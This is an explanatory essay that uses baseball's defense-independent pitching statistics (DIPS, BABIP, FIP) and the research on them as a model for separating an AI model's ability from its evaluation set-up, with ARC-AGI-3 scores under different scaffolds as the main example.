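# Defense-independent pitching statistics as a model for separating AI capability from evaluation set-up in benchmark scores

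## What do a pitcher's record and an AI benchmark score have in common?

Defense-independent pitching statistics, or DIPS, are baseball statistics that measure a pitcher's performance using only events that his fielders do not affect. Voros McCracken proposed them on an internet newsgroup in 1999, and his 2001 article for Baseball Prospectus, a publisher of baseball analysis, made them widely known. He had concluded that once a batter puts the ball into the field, which major-league pitcher threw it has little effect on whether it becomes a hit. By then, people had spent more than a century judging pitchers partly by the hits they gave up.

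AI evaluation has a similar problem with credit. Laboratories and testing organizations publish scores under the name of a model, meaning the trained AI system itself, but a score also depends on the software that gives the model its tasks and stores what it has done so far, the instructions written for it, and the procedure used to mark its answers. A score can therefore change a lot without any change to the model. DIPS gave baseball a way to divide the credit, and the question is whether the same reasoning would work for models.

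### How a pitcher gets his record

In baseball, two teams take turns batting over nine innings, and each turn lasts until the fielding team puts out three of the batting team's players. The pitcher throws to one batter at a time. Seven fielders stand behind the pitcher, and a catcher is behind the batter.

A batter's turn can end without any of the seven fielders behind the pitcher having to make a play. Three strikes (broadly, pitches that he misses or should have swung at) put him out, which is called a strikeout. Four pitches outside the strike zone that he doesn't swing at give him a walk, which lets him go to first base. He also goes to first base if a pitch hits him. If he hits the ball over the outfield fence, it is a home run, and he and every runner on base score. In nearly all other cases he has put a ball in play, which means that it stays in the park and fielders can try to turn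 it into an out. Analysts call the share of balls in play that become hits the batting average on balls in play, or BABIP.

The pitcher and the batter determine most strikeouts and walks, with some influence from the catcher and the umpire who calls the pitches. Home runs also depend on the ballpark, because fences are closer in some parks than in others and the ball carries farther in thin air. McCracken's list of defense-independent events in Baseball Prospectus included home runs with the qualifier "essentially", which is sensible because an outfielder occasionally reaches over the fence and catches a ball that would have been a home run.

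Almost everyone on the field has some influence on what happens to a ball in play. The pitcher may have fooled the batter into weak contact, and the fielders may be fast or slow, or happen to be standing in the right place. McCracken thought people forgot that the batter matters too. He described a childhood game in which the pitcher lobbed the ball over the plate for the batter to hit as hard as he liked. Batters still sometimes popped it up for an easy catch, and it would be odd to credit the pitcher for those outs.

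The traditional summary of all this is the earned run average (ERA), the number of earned runs a pitcher allows per nine innings. In 2000 Dave Burba of Cleveland allowed 95 earned runs in 191 innings, so his ERA was 9 × 95 ÷ 191, or 4.48. He faced 848 batters, struck out 180, walked 91 and gave up 19 home runs. The other 558, except for the few he hit with a pitch, put a ball in play. They made up about two thirds of the batters he faced and had 180 of the 199 hits he allowed.

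The word "earned" is meant to keep a pitcher from being blamed for his teammates' mistakes. An official scorer, whom the league appoints to keep the record of the game, decides whether a batter reached base through a hit or a fielder's error, and leaves out runs that would not have scored without the errors. But the scorer only charges an error when a fielder botches a play. If an outfielder is too slow to get near the ball, the scorer records a hit, and any runs that follow count against the pitcher.

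Luck and teammates also affect ERA in other ways. Three singles often produce a run when they come in one inning, but usually don't when spread over three. A pitcher who leaves the game with runners on base is still responsible for them, so his ERA can rise if the next pitcher gives up a hit that lets them score.

### How a model gets its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A task may be a mathematics question, a bug in a computer program or, as in the example below, a game. The evaluator gives the model each task in a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. For a simple question, the model only has to write an answer.

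Longer tasks require a scaffold, often called a harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied how scaffolds affect benchmark results, a scaffold can give the model a terminal or a search tool, choose which earlier material stays in view and which gets summarized, supply planning prompts, call other models, or take a majority vote over several attempts. They also found that a scaffold that improves one model can hurt another. For tasks of this kind, the published score is always the score of a system, meaning one model running in one scaffold.

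The score also depends on the grader, which decides whether an answer counts as correct. The grader can be a suite of software tests, an answer-matching rule, another model or a person. The choice of grader can affect the score even when an answer is clearly right. For example, a rule written to match "0.5" may reject "1/2", which any human marker would accept.

Finally, the evaluator calculates the percentage of tasks passed, so a system that passes 350 out of 500 scores 70%. The score also depends on the run settings, such as how much reasoning the evaluator lets the model do before it answers and how many attempts it gets. Chance affects the score too, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. The scaffold, prompt, grader and run settings together make up the evaluation set-up.

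### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much the set-up can matter. It consists of small turn-based games whose rules the model isn't given. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions at each step, and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

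The grading is also unusual. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, as ARC Prize describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A system that wins every game through long trial and error scores lower, so the percentage reflects a decision about what deserves credit.

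ARC Prize runs models in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories so the model can keep using them.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard scaffold. Both runs used the same games, grader and trained model.

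Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown the same pattern in September, when ARC Prize published results for every reasoning setting. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best Standard run. Extra reasoning therefore appeared to help the model a lot in the Standard scaffold and very little with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

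A third kind of scaffold can raise scores even more. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public games, but it scored 95.35% in Schema. Some of that gain came from the run settings, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

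In July 2026, OpenAI and the foundation disagreed about which of these numbers belongs to the model. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol that month with two memory features switched on and published the outcome as *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers both sides. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. The foundation replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to report both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

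OpenAI's point seems hard to deny. The foundation's answer is reasonable too, but a common scaffold is fair only in that every model gets the same one, and it may still suit some models better than others. Suppose a league made every pitcher work in front of the same seven fielders, and the infielders were slow. Pitchers who mostly give up ground balls would suffer more than the rest.

Something similar may be happening on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that in the Standard scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score per model, has Astra at 100%, Fable at 97.72% and Argon at 97.46%. The table doesn't list the scaffold, but the Astra and Argon scores match those Faisal gives for the Provider Adapter, and Fable's is so far above its Standard score that it presumably comes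 from an adapter too. If so, changing the scaffold raised Argon's score by about 48 points, Astra's by 30 and Fable's by 17, and moved Astra ahead of Fable.

The swap at the top is weaker evidence than it looks, because such small gaps near the ceiling may be mostly chance. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable by a little over two points with the adapter, but it lost more than one point when it moved from the "high" reasoning setting to "max", which should have helped it if anything. The adapter software also differs by developer, so a ranking under it compares whole systems. The unequal gains are harder to dismiss, although a model that starts at 81% has no room to gain 48 points.

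### The proposed correspondence

The baseball comparison pairs the parts of the two measurements as follows.

| Baseball | AI evaluation | Part in the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcher | Model | The one whose lasting ability people want to know |
| Fielders | Scaffold | Help to turn the work of the pitcher or model into a result |
| Official scorer | Grader | Decides how a result counts |
| Season | Evaluation run | One round of measurement, which can be followed by another |

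No published work appears to draw this comparison, so the table is a hypothesis. The analogy is weaker in some rows than in others. For instance, a scaffold takes part in a model's work from the first step, while fielders act only after the batter has hit the ball.

The hypothesis is useful only if some part of a model's results, like a pitcher's strikeouts, reappears when evaluators replace the scaffold, reword the prompt or change the grader. The rest would change with the set-up, as hits on balls in play largely do. The property to look for is persistence, the degree to which differences between pitchers or between models reappear when someone measures them again.

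A wide gap between two scores of one model, like the 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, does not show whether differences between models persist when the scaffold changes. If every model gained 30 points from the same change of scaffold, the differences between them would stay the same, and the scaffold would not hinder comparison. If the gains varied from model to model with no pattern, a ranking made in one scaffold would poorly predict the ranking in another. Telling these cases apart requires measuring many models, each in more than one set-up, much as McCracken needed many pitchers and more than one season.

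## How did baseball researchers test whether pitchers control balls in play?

Around the end of the 1999 season, McCracken started to think about how to separate a pitcher's work from that of his fielders, which the analyst Keith Woolner ranked among the great unsolved problems of baseball research. He first sorted the events in a pitcher's record by whether fielders could affect them, then tested whether pitchers control what happens to balls in play.

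### Rebuilding a record without the fielders

In his January 2001 article for Baseball Prospectus, McCracken classified walks, strikeouts, home runs and hit batters as defense-independent. He classified wins, losses, runs, earned runs, hits, innings and sacrifices (outs that move a runner along) as defense-dependent. Innings depend on the defense because an inning is three outs, and fielders make most outs. Fielders therefore affect both numbers used to calculate ERA, earned runs and innings.

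McCracken had first posted his method to the newsgroup on November 18, 1999, under his nickname, Voros. Voros (1999), in *Defense Independent Pitching Stats (Intro)*, gave a calculation that runs roughly as follows:

1. Turn the pitcher's strikeouts, walks, home runs and hit batters into rates, and adjust each rate for his home park and his league.
2. Apply the adjusted rates to the number of batters he actually faced, which gives new totals for those four events.
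3. Treat the remaining batters as having put a ball in play, and give them singles, doubles, triples and outs at the league-average rates.
4. Estimate earned runs from the rebuilt totals, using a formula that assigns a run value to each kind of event, and work out an ERA.

The 2001 article shows the result for Dave Burba's 2000 season.

| | Batters faced | Innings | Hits | Home runs | Earned runs | Walks | Strikeouts | ERA |
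|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 848 | 191 | 199 | 19 | 95 | 91 | 180 | 4.48 |
| Rebuilt | 848 | 195 | 185 | 18 | 89 | 93 | 179 | 4.13 |

Burba's home runs, walks and strikeouts barely move, and they move at all only because of park effects and a few minor adjustments. The big change is in hits. McCracken measured these with a rate he called hits per balls in play, which is BABIP under another name:

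(hits − home runs) ÷ (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − hit batters)

According to Baseball Reference, a statistics site, Burba hit two batters that year, so his rate was 180 ÷ 556, or .324. The rate in the rebuilt line is about 167 ÷ 556, or .300, so the calculation turned 13 of his hits into outs. Those 13 outs make up a little over four innings, which is why the rebuilt line has more innings and fewer runs.

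In the 1999 post, McCracken stressed that he was only removing whatever the defense could have affected. This does not assume that pitchers have no effect on balls in play. A reader, James Fraser, objected that the method would penalize pitchers who seldom give up hits. McCracken replied that such pitchers mostly get their low hit totals from strikeouts, which DIPS keeps. Suppose two pitchers each face 800 batters, and one allows 450 balls in play while the other allows 600. At a league-average rate of .300, the first gives up 135 hits and the second 180, not counting home runs. Fraser's objection would still hold for a pitcher who could keep balls in play from becoming hits, so McCracken had to find out whether such pitchers existed.

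His first clue was that the rebuilt ERAs ranged from about 2.40 to about 7.00, almost as widely as actual ERAs. He had expected them to be much closer together once every pitcher had the same rate of hits on balls in play. The wide range rules out the idea that pitchers differ mainly in that rate, although they could still differ in it to a smaller degree.

### Do the same pitchers do well again?

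Two days after his first post, Voros (1999) reported a direct test in *Defense Independent Pitching Stats (An Explanation)*. He compared the 1998 and 1999 rates of the 60 pitchers who had worked at least 162 innings in both seasons. He calculated walks as a share of all batters, strikeouts as a share of those who didn't walk, home runs as a share of batted balls, and hits as a share of balls in play. Because each event is measured against only the batters who could still produce it, a high strikeout rate, for example, doesn't make a pitcher look good at preventing home runs.

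He calculated each rate's correlation between seasons, which is 1 if a straight line predicts one season's figures perfectly from the previous season's and 0 if it doesn't help at all. He also listed the pitchers with the ten highest and ten lowest rates in each season and counted how many appeared on the same list twice.

| Rate | Correlation, 1998 to 1999 | In the highest ten both years | In the lowest ten both years | Moved from one list to the other |
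|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts | .792 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Walks | .681 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Home runs | .505 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Hits on balls in play | .153 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row is close to what chance alone would produce. If a pitcher's place in 1998 had nothing to do with his place in 1999, one sixth of each list of ten, or 1.7 pitchers, would make the same list again. That is 3.3 repeats from the two lists together, and another 3.3 pitchers would switch lists. Four pitchers repeated for hits on balls in play, while eleven repeated for strikeouts.

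The two pitchers who switched, Greg Maddux and Kevin Millwood, were teammates in Atlanta. Maddux had the fifth-lowest rate of hits on balls in play in 1998 and the fourth-highest in 1999, while Millwood went from the eighth-highest to the lowest. A change in Atlanta's fielding could hardly explain both shifts, since it should have moved both pitchers' rates in the same direction.

Even when a pitcher's rate was high in both years, his pitching may not have been the cause. Pedro Astacio, who was among the ten highest in both years, pitched for Colorado, where the thin air helps hitters. Aaron Sele, who had the highest rate in both years, had poor fielders and a home park that favored hitters. McCracken suspected that having the same fielders and park might explain any correlation between the two years.

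The correlation of .153 is imprecise because it comes from only 60 pitchers and one pair of seasons. McCracken had earlier found correlations in a larger database of about .2 to .25 for hits other than home runs, compared with .45 to .5 for home runs and .65 to .8 for walks and strikeouts. Both analyses ranked the statistics in the same order. These results rule out a skill large enough to stand out in a single season, but a small one could easily go undetected.

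When Voros ran the same comparison for hitters, the correlation was between .35 and .40. A regular hitter puts fewer balls in play in a season than a regular starting pitcher allows, so chance should affect his rate more. The comparison still showed lasting differences among hitters, so hits on balls in play are not too erratic for a skill to show.

### Is it the pitcher or his team?

McCracken next examined the remaining correlation in Baseball Prospectus. The rate of the rest of a pitcher's team predicted his rate the following year better than his own rate did. If a pitcher's own rate reflected a skill, it should have been the best predictor. Teammates share a park and a set of fielders, so both probably matter more than the small differences between pitchers.

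The comparison does favor the team somewhat, because chance distorts a team's rate much less than a pitcher's. A team allows about 4,500 balls in play a season, while 600 is a lot for one pitcher, according to Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense*, a page of readers' letters with replies from McCracken and Woolner. But a steady rate is useful for prediction only if it reflects real differences between teams, and Woolner found that teams' rates correlated at about .50 from one year to the next between 1979 and 1999. He put the gap between typical good and bad defensive teams at more than a hundred hits a season.

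### Looking for a hidden skill

A correlation across all pitchers can mislead when the pitchers differ in other ways. For instance, a pitcher who is good at preventing hits may move to a team with slow fielders, and his hit rate will then look erratic. To address this, McCracken matched pitchers who had allowed very different numbers of hits but were alike in every other statistical category and in factors such as age, throwing hand and their team's rate. He then compared their results the next year.

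In the second year, the pitchers who had given up many hits in the first allowed a hit rate of .292 on balls in play, and those who had given up few allowed .291. The difference is less than one hit over 600 balls in play. The two groups also had identical ERAs. McCracken didn't report how many pitchers were in each group or how far apart their rates had been at the start, so it is hard to judge how small a skill he could have detected.

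He also ran the test in reverse, matching pitchers on everything except strikeouts. The group with more strikeouts kept striking out more batters the next year, gave up far fewer hits, and had a significantly lower ERA. This control shows that matching doesn't remove every difference between pitchers, since the difference in strikeouts lasted.

A pitcher's hit rate could fluctuate and still contain information about his quality that the other statistics miss, such as how hard batters were hitting his pitches. If so, it should help predict his ERA. McCracken checked this with statistics like Component ERA, which estimates ERA from the hits, walks and other events a pitcher allows. Component ERA predicted the next year's ERA better than ERA itself did, but replacing the pitcher's own hit rate with his team's average made the prediction much better still.

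The improvement grew as the number of innings fell, which makes sense if a pitcher's own rate is mostly noise, because small samples are noisier. McCracken concluded that hit rates were an especially poor way to judge relief pitchers, who work far fewer innings than starters. He gave no correlations for this test, so readers had to take the size of the improvement on trust.

His last argument was based on whole careers. Most pitchers with many innings had career rates between .280 and .290, and he judged the overall spread to be about what chance would produce, especially after adjusting for parks and other advantages. This was the weakest part of his case, and Woolner challenged it within two weeks with a study of long careers.

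### What could explain the result?

McCracken ended the article with several possible explanations, and they lead to quite different conclusions about pitchers. One was that scouts use blunt rules about height and fastball speed to narrow an enormous pool of young players, and those rules may screen out pitchers who would have been exceptions. Another was that there may be a limit to how well anyone can prevent hits on balls in play, and that a pitcher has to reach it before he can come close to the major leagues.

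If either explanation is right, preventing hits is a real skill, and major-league pitchers all have about the same amount of it. McCracken was careless about this distinction, writing in one place that there was little if any difference among major-league pitchers in this ability and in another that they didn't appear to have it. Only the first statement follows from his tests, which compare major-league pitchers with one another. A test on a handful of leading AI models would have the same limitation, because a skill that all of them had mastered would not show up in a comparison between them.

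McCracken had a little evidence from fielders, whom no scout had picked for their pitching. Teams occasionally let them pitch, and in 38 innings they had done better on balls in play than regular pitchers. He noted that 38 innings are too few to support a conclusion.

McCracken also considered that noise from the many things affecting a ball in play could completely hide a real ability. Woolner argued for a version of this in his reply in Baseball Prospectus, saying that one season's noise was probably hiding a small but real difference between pitchers. McCracken himself seems to have favored a fourth explanation, that people give the pitcher credit or blame that belongs to the batter. This is the idea behind his story of the childhood game.

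By February 2001 he had softened his position, accepting in his replies to readers in Baseball Prospectus that pitchers probably do differ a little. He also named two likely exceptions: knuckleball pitchers, who throw the ball with almost no spin so that it wobbles unpredictably, and extreme submarine pitchers, who release it from very low down. Both seemed to allow fewer hits on balls in play than most pitchers.

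Pitchers who mostly give up ground balls also seemed to differ slightly from those who mostly give up fly balls. In 2000, batters hit .305 on balls in play against ground-ball pitchers and .293 against fly-ball pitchers, a difference of about seven hits per 600 balls in play. McCracken thought that the extra doubles and triples off fly-ball pitchers canceled most of their advantage.

Voros had also looked into ground balls on the newsgroup. He compared actual earned runs with the DIPS estimate for the ten leading ground-ball pitchers in the American League in 1999. He gave the combined difference as 2 runs, but his figures add up to 1,017 actual runs and 1,005 estimated runs, a difference of 12, which is still only about 1% of the total. The estimates for individual pitchers were off by as much as 17 runs, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors mostly canceled out.

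### FIP, the short version

DIPS takes several steps and needs park adjustments, but Tom Tango, an analyst who wrote as Tangotiger, reduced the idea to one line of arithmetic. His *Defensive Responsibility Spectrum (DRS)* arranged events by the pitcher's share of responsibility. His informed guesses put that share at 95% or more for strikeouts and walks, and at 90% or more for home runs, ignoring the park. He put singles, doubles, triples and most outs on batted balls in a gray area between pitcher and fielders. He also left out a few of the pitcher's events, such as hit batters, because they are rare and hard to find in old records.

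That left three events, and with them he built fielding independent pitching, or FIP:

FIP = (13 × home runs + 3 × walks − 2 × strikeouts) ÷ innings + C

Tango's first version of FIP had no constant C, so an average pitcher scored 1.22 and Randy Johnson, one of the best in the game, scored −1.14. These scores are hard to interpret. Adding C, usually around 3.2, makes the average FIP match the average ERA. Baseball Prospectus' *View details for FIP* also credits Clay Dreslough with the idea, under the name Defense-Independent Component ERA.

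Balls in play produce runs even though they don't appear in the formula. *FIP*, a wiki entry on the statistic, explains that each weight shows how many more or fewer runs an event produces than an average ball in play. The weight for an average ball in play is therefore zero.

The weights are easy to check with run values, which measure how much each event raised or lowered the runs a team could expect to score. *Baseball Player Won-Loss Records* reproduces the values for 2002 to 2004, when a home run was worth 1.394 runs, a double 0.772, a single 0.465, a walk 0.315 and an out −0.278. If 30% of balls in play become hits, and three quarters of those are singles and the rest doubles, the average hit is worth about 0.54 runs. The average ball in play is then worth 0.3 × 0.54 − 0.7 × 0.278, or about −0.03 runs.

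A home run is therefore worth about 1.43 runs more than a ball in play, and a walk about 0.35 more. A strikeout, counted as an ordinary out, is worth about 0.25 less. Multiplying by nine, because ERA is measured per nine innings, gives 12.8, 3.1 and −2.2, which round to Tango's 13, 3 and −2.

For Burba in 2000, the three terms are 13 × 19 = 247, 3 × 91 = 273 and 2 × 180 = 360. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 160. Dividing by 191 innings gives 0.84, and adding 3.2 gives a FIP of 4.04, close to the 4.13 from McCracken's much longer calculation. Published figures vary slightly because some sites count hit batters with the walks and choose a different constant. Baseball Reference lists Burba's FIP as 4.00, and *Dave Burba*, Baseball Prospectus' page of his career statistics, lists it as 4.08.

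Burba's four full seasons in Cleveland show how much FIP and ERA can differ. The ERA and FIP figures below come from Baseball Reference, and the BABIP figures from Baseball Prospectus.

| Season | ERA | FIP | BABIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4.11 | 4.88 | .285 |
| 1999 | 4.25 | 4.74 | .286 |
| 2000 | 4.47 | 4.00 | .324 |
| 2001 | 6.21 | 4.00 | .349 |

Burba's ERA rose a little each year and then jumped in 2001, but his FIP improved in 2000 and was just as good in 2001. Most of the difference comes from balls in play, which became hits far more often in those last two seasons. Tango treated ERA as the sum of FIP, the pitcher's influence on gray-area events, fielding and luck, which leaves several possible reasons for the extra hits. Cleveland's fielders may have slipped, Burba may have been unlucky, or batters may have been hitting a 34-year-old pitcher harder. FIP can't distinguish between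 these because it treats every ball in play as average.

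## How much control do pitchers have, according to later studies?

McCracken's tests could have missed a small skill at preventing hits on balls in play. Later researchers used longer records and found that pitchers do differ in this skill. But the differences are small, and it can take most of a career to tell which pitchers are better at it.

In 2001, Woolner made an early attempt to test whether pitchers have any control over hits on balls in play. As The Hardball Times' *Confessions of a DIPS apostate* recounts, he compared 70 pitchers who had long careers with a larger sample of 338 that included shorter ones. If preventing hits were all luck, about 35 of the 70 should have had a BABIP below the larger sample's median, but 39 (56%) did. Luck alone often produces a gap of four, and Woolner conceded that his evidence wasn't overwhelming.

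McCracken revised his method in 2002. The new version, DIPS 2.0, adjusted for knuckleball pitchers, left- and right-handers, and strikeout rates. He described the differences between pitchers in preventing hits as "statistically significant if generally not very relevant" (quoted in Tippett, 2003). *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?* (Tippett, 2003) did the most to show how large those differences are.

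### Ninety years of pitching records

Tom Tippett tested McCracken's finding after customers of Diamond Mind Baseball, a simulation game he worked on, asked whether it would change the game. He collected 29,973 seasons by 6,004 pitchers, from 1913 to 2002, and compared each pitcher's BABIP with his league and team averages. If pitchers have no influence on balls in play, the gap between a pitcher's BABIP and his team's should vary randomly from year to year.

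Tippett found 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons in which a pitcher faced at least 400 batters each time. These are the correlations between the first season and the second:

| Rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strikeouts | .73 |
| Walks | .66 |
| Hit batters | .36 |
| Home runs | .29 |
| BABIP, compared with the league | .16 |
| BABIP, compared with the pitcher's own team | .09 |

The fifth figure almost matches the .153 that McCracken got from 60 pitchers. The fall from .16 to .09 suggests that much of this correlation came from pitchers keeping the same park and fielders, as McCracken had suspected. The remaining .09 is tiny, but if the true correlation were zero, chance would rarely produce a figure above .03 in a sample this large.

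The comparison with teammates probably overcorrects, though, because a team's BABIP also depends on how good its pitchers are. A good pitcher on a good staff therefore looks ordinary. Greg Maddux saved 97 hits over his career compared with the league but only 69 compared with his teammates, and Tippett thought the higher number might be closer to Maddux's real ability. The league comparison has the opposite problem, because it gives the pitcher credit for the effects of his park and fielders. Tippett was not fully satisfied with either baseline.

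The correlation for home runs was .29, lower than the figure of about .5 that McCracken's data had suggested. In *Tippett and DIPS*, TangoTiger (2003) found a correlation of only .20 for seasons from 1969 to 2002, slightly below the .22 for other hits. The figure for other hits is inflated, however, because Tango divided by all batters faced, which gave pitchers credit for their strikeouts. Still, home runs are a much less reliable sign of skill than strikeouts. According to The Hardball Times, John Burnson found in 2005 that a pitcher's home run rate depends mostly on how many outfield fly balls he allows. Dave Studeman then created xFIP, a version of FIP that assumes an average share of those fly balls become home runs. David Gassko later found that pitchers have some influence on that share too.

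### How a weak correlation can hide a real skill

A pitcher can have his own underlying BABIP even if his results vary widely from year to year. Suppose he is good enough to allow six fewer hits than average over a season of 600 balls in play. Luck typically moves his total by about 11 hits in either direction, so he will look worse than average in nearly three seasons out of ten. Over 10,000 balls in play, the same skill prevents 100 hits, while luck typically moves the total by only about 46. Career totals can therefore show whether pitchers differ in this skill when comparing pairs of seasons does not.

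Tippett therefore added up each pitcher's career. Charlie Hough, a knuckleballer, ranked first. He allowed 371 fewer hits on balls in play than an average pitcher in his league would have, and 299 fewer than he would have at his teammates' rate. Over 11,586 balls in play, the second figure would have been within 116 of zero 99% of the time by luck alone. Hough was more than six standard deviations from the average, much too far for luck to explain even for the most extreme of 6,004 pitchers.

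The broader test covered the 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play. If only luck separated them from their teammates, three or four should have landed outside the 99% range. More than 40 did, or over 12%.

Knuckleball pitchers account for only part of this result. McCracken had already named them as a likely exception, and six of them were among the top 35 in career hits saved, a large number for such a rare pitch. But Tom Seaver, Catfish Hunter and Warren Spahn, who were not knuckleballers, each saved more than 180 hits compared with their teammates.

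Some of McCracken's examples also look different over a longer period. In Tippett's chart of Maddux's whole career, the swing between 1998 and 1999 interrupts about a decade of good results. Jamie Moyer, whom McCracken had described as nothing special at preventing hits, did better than average in every season from 1996 to 2002 except 2000, while pitching in several home parks. Tippett picked these careers by hand, so they illustrate the point but add little statistical evidence.

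Lowering BABIP by even a few points can save many runs over a career, because nearly three quarters of all batters put a ball in play. Tippett estimated that the hits Hough prevented were worth 150 to 175 runs. He put Maddux's success in avoiding home runs at about 200 runs, and Roger Clemens's extra strikeouts at 250 to 280.

In a reply that TangoTiger posted, Tippett said his work supported several of McCracken's main observations, including that pitchers have much less influence than most people had believed. By then the two men nearly agreed. They differed mostly over whether the skill is big enough to matter, which depends on whether one is judging a season or a career.

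### Who gets to have a long career?

Pitchers with long careers are also a biased sample, because teams stop using pitchers who do badly. Tippett grouped pitchers by the number of batters they faced in their careers and found that those who lasted longer were better at almost everything, including preventing hits on balls in play.

| Batters faced in career | Extra hits per 1,000 balls in play, compared with league | Compared with own team |
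|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | +17 | +15 |
| 1,000–1,999 | +6 | +4 |
| 2,000–2,999 | +2 | +1 |
| 3,000–3,999 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | −4 | −3 |

He concluded that preventing hits is as much of a skill as anything else a pitcher does. He also noted that "average" is a high standard, because pitchers who faced at least 6,000 batters in their careers accounted for more than half of all batters faced since 1913, so the league average mostly describes established pitchers. He estimated that if the worst pitchers hadn't lost their jobs, about 20% of the long-career group would have fallen outside the range that luck could explain.

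The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same pattern would appear if BABIP were pure luck. A new pitcher who gives up many unlucky hits may be sent back to the minor leagues before his average recovers, so his bad start becomes his career record. A reader made the related point in TangoTiger's *SABR 301* (2003) that the number of balls in play a pitcher allows depends on how much his manager uses him, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

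This objection is weaker for the career totals. A very lucky first season might save a pitcher 20 hits and keep him in the league. That luck alone won't put him outside the 99% range, because over 6,000 balls in play he would have to allow about 90 hits more or fewer than he would at his teammates' rate.

Selection also happens before pitchers reach the major leagues. According to The Hardball Times, Clay Davenport found that minor-league pitchers who eventually reached the majors had allowed a lower BABIP than those who didn't. This fits McCracken's suggestion about screening by scouts. Teams may also have promoted some pitchers because they were lucky, so the study probably overstates the difference in skill.

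### How much is luck?

In August 2003, Tango, Erik Allen and Arvin Hsu tried to work out how much of the variation in BABIP comes from each source. They did this in the public discussion under *DIPS year-to-year correlations, 1972-1992* (TangoTiger, 2003), and Tango later wrote up the work as *Solving DIPS*.

They measured variation with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical pitcher is from the average. Among pitchers with about 700 balls in play in a season, the standard deviation of BABIP was about 20 points (a point is .001). They had to work out how much of that variation came from luck, pitchers, fielders and parks.

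Luck was the easiest part. If every ball in play has the same probability *p* of becoming a hit, luck alone gives the BABIP of a pitcher with *n* balls in play a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent sources add up. Hsu's equation was therefore:

observed variance = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + true variance

Allen had already run simulations with different amounts of true variation, and a standard deviation of 12 points fitted the real data best. Hsu's equation gave nearly the same results for pitchers with anywhere from 200 to 800 balls in play.

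Those 12 points cover everything except luck. Tango estimated 4 points for parks, using 21 years of data, and 6 points for fielders, using a measure of how many balls they turn into outs. He attributed the rest to the pitcher. Since 12² − 6² − 4² = 92, that leaves the square root of 92, or a little under 10 points.

| Source | Standard deviation, in points | Tango's share | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
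| Luck | 16 | 44% | 63% |
| Pitcher | 10 | 28% | 25% |
| Fielders | 6 | 17% | 9% |
| Park | 4 | 11% | 4% |

Tango got his percentages by dividing each standard deviation by the sum of all four. But standard deviations don't add up this way, so the last column, which uses their squares, is a better guide. By that measure, luck accounts for nearly two thirds of the differences between pitchers in a full season, and the pitchers themselves for about a quarter.

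Before the calculation, Tango had guessed that fielders mattered more than pitchers. The new estimate reversed the order, but it is uncertain because the pitcher's share is whatever remains after subtracting the others, so it includes any errors in them. Tango warned that the true figure for fielders could be from 5 to 8 points, and at 8 the pitcher's figure also falls to 8. Another contributor, Chris R, noted that fielders may do better behind one pitcher than another, and the calculation would wrongly credit that difference to the pitcher. He also suggested leaving out about 45 seasons by Hough and two other knuckleballers, Phil and Joe Niekro. Those seasons probably made pitchers look more varied than most are.

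The estimate for luck is much more reliable because it follows from the number of balls in play. Over 700 balls in play, a pitcher one standard deviation better than average allows about seven fewer hits, which is worth about six runs, while luck typically changes his total by about 12 hits. Tango concluded that pitchers have a real skill and that BABIP is a poor way to measure it.

### How many pitchers differ from the average?

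A low correlation could mean that a few pitchers have a lot of skill or that many have a little. *A Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model for Pitching Metrics* (Piette, Braunstein and colleagues, 2010) estimates how many pitchers differ from the average on each of about twenty statistics, using around 2,500 pitchers from 1974 to 2008. Its Bayesian model assumes that a pitcher's true level is either the league average or a level of his own, and estimates which is more likely from the consistency of his seasons.

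The model put about 80% of starting pitchers and 84% of relievers in the group with their own level of BABIP, compared with 97% of starters for FIP. Piette and colleagues also measured how certain these group assignments were for individual pitchers. The assignments were much less certain for BABIP than for starters' FIP, and they rated BABIP's signal as moderate. Most pitchers probably differ from the average in BABIP, but it is often hard to tell which ones.

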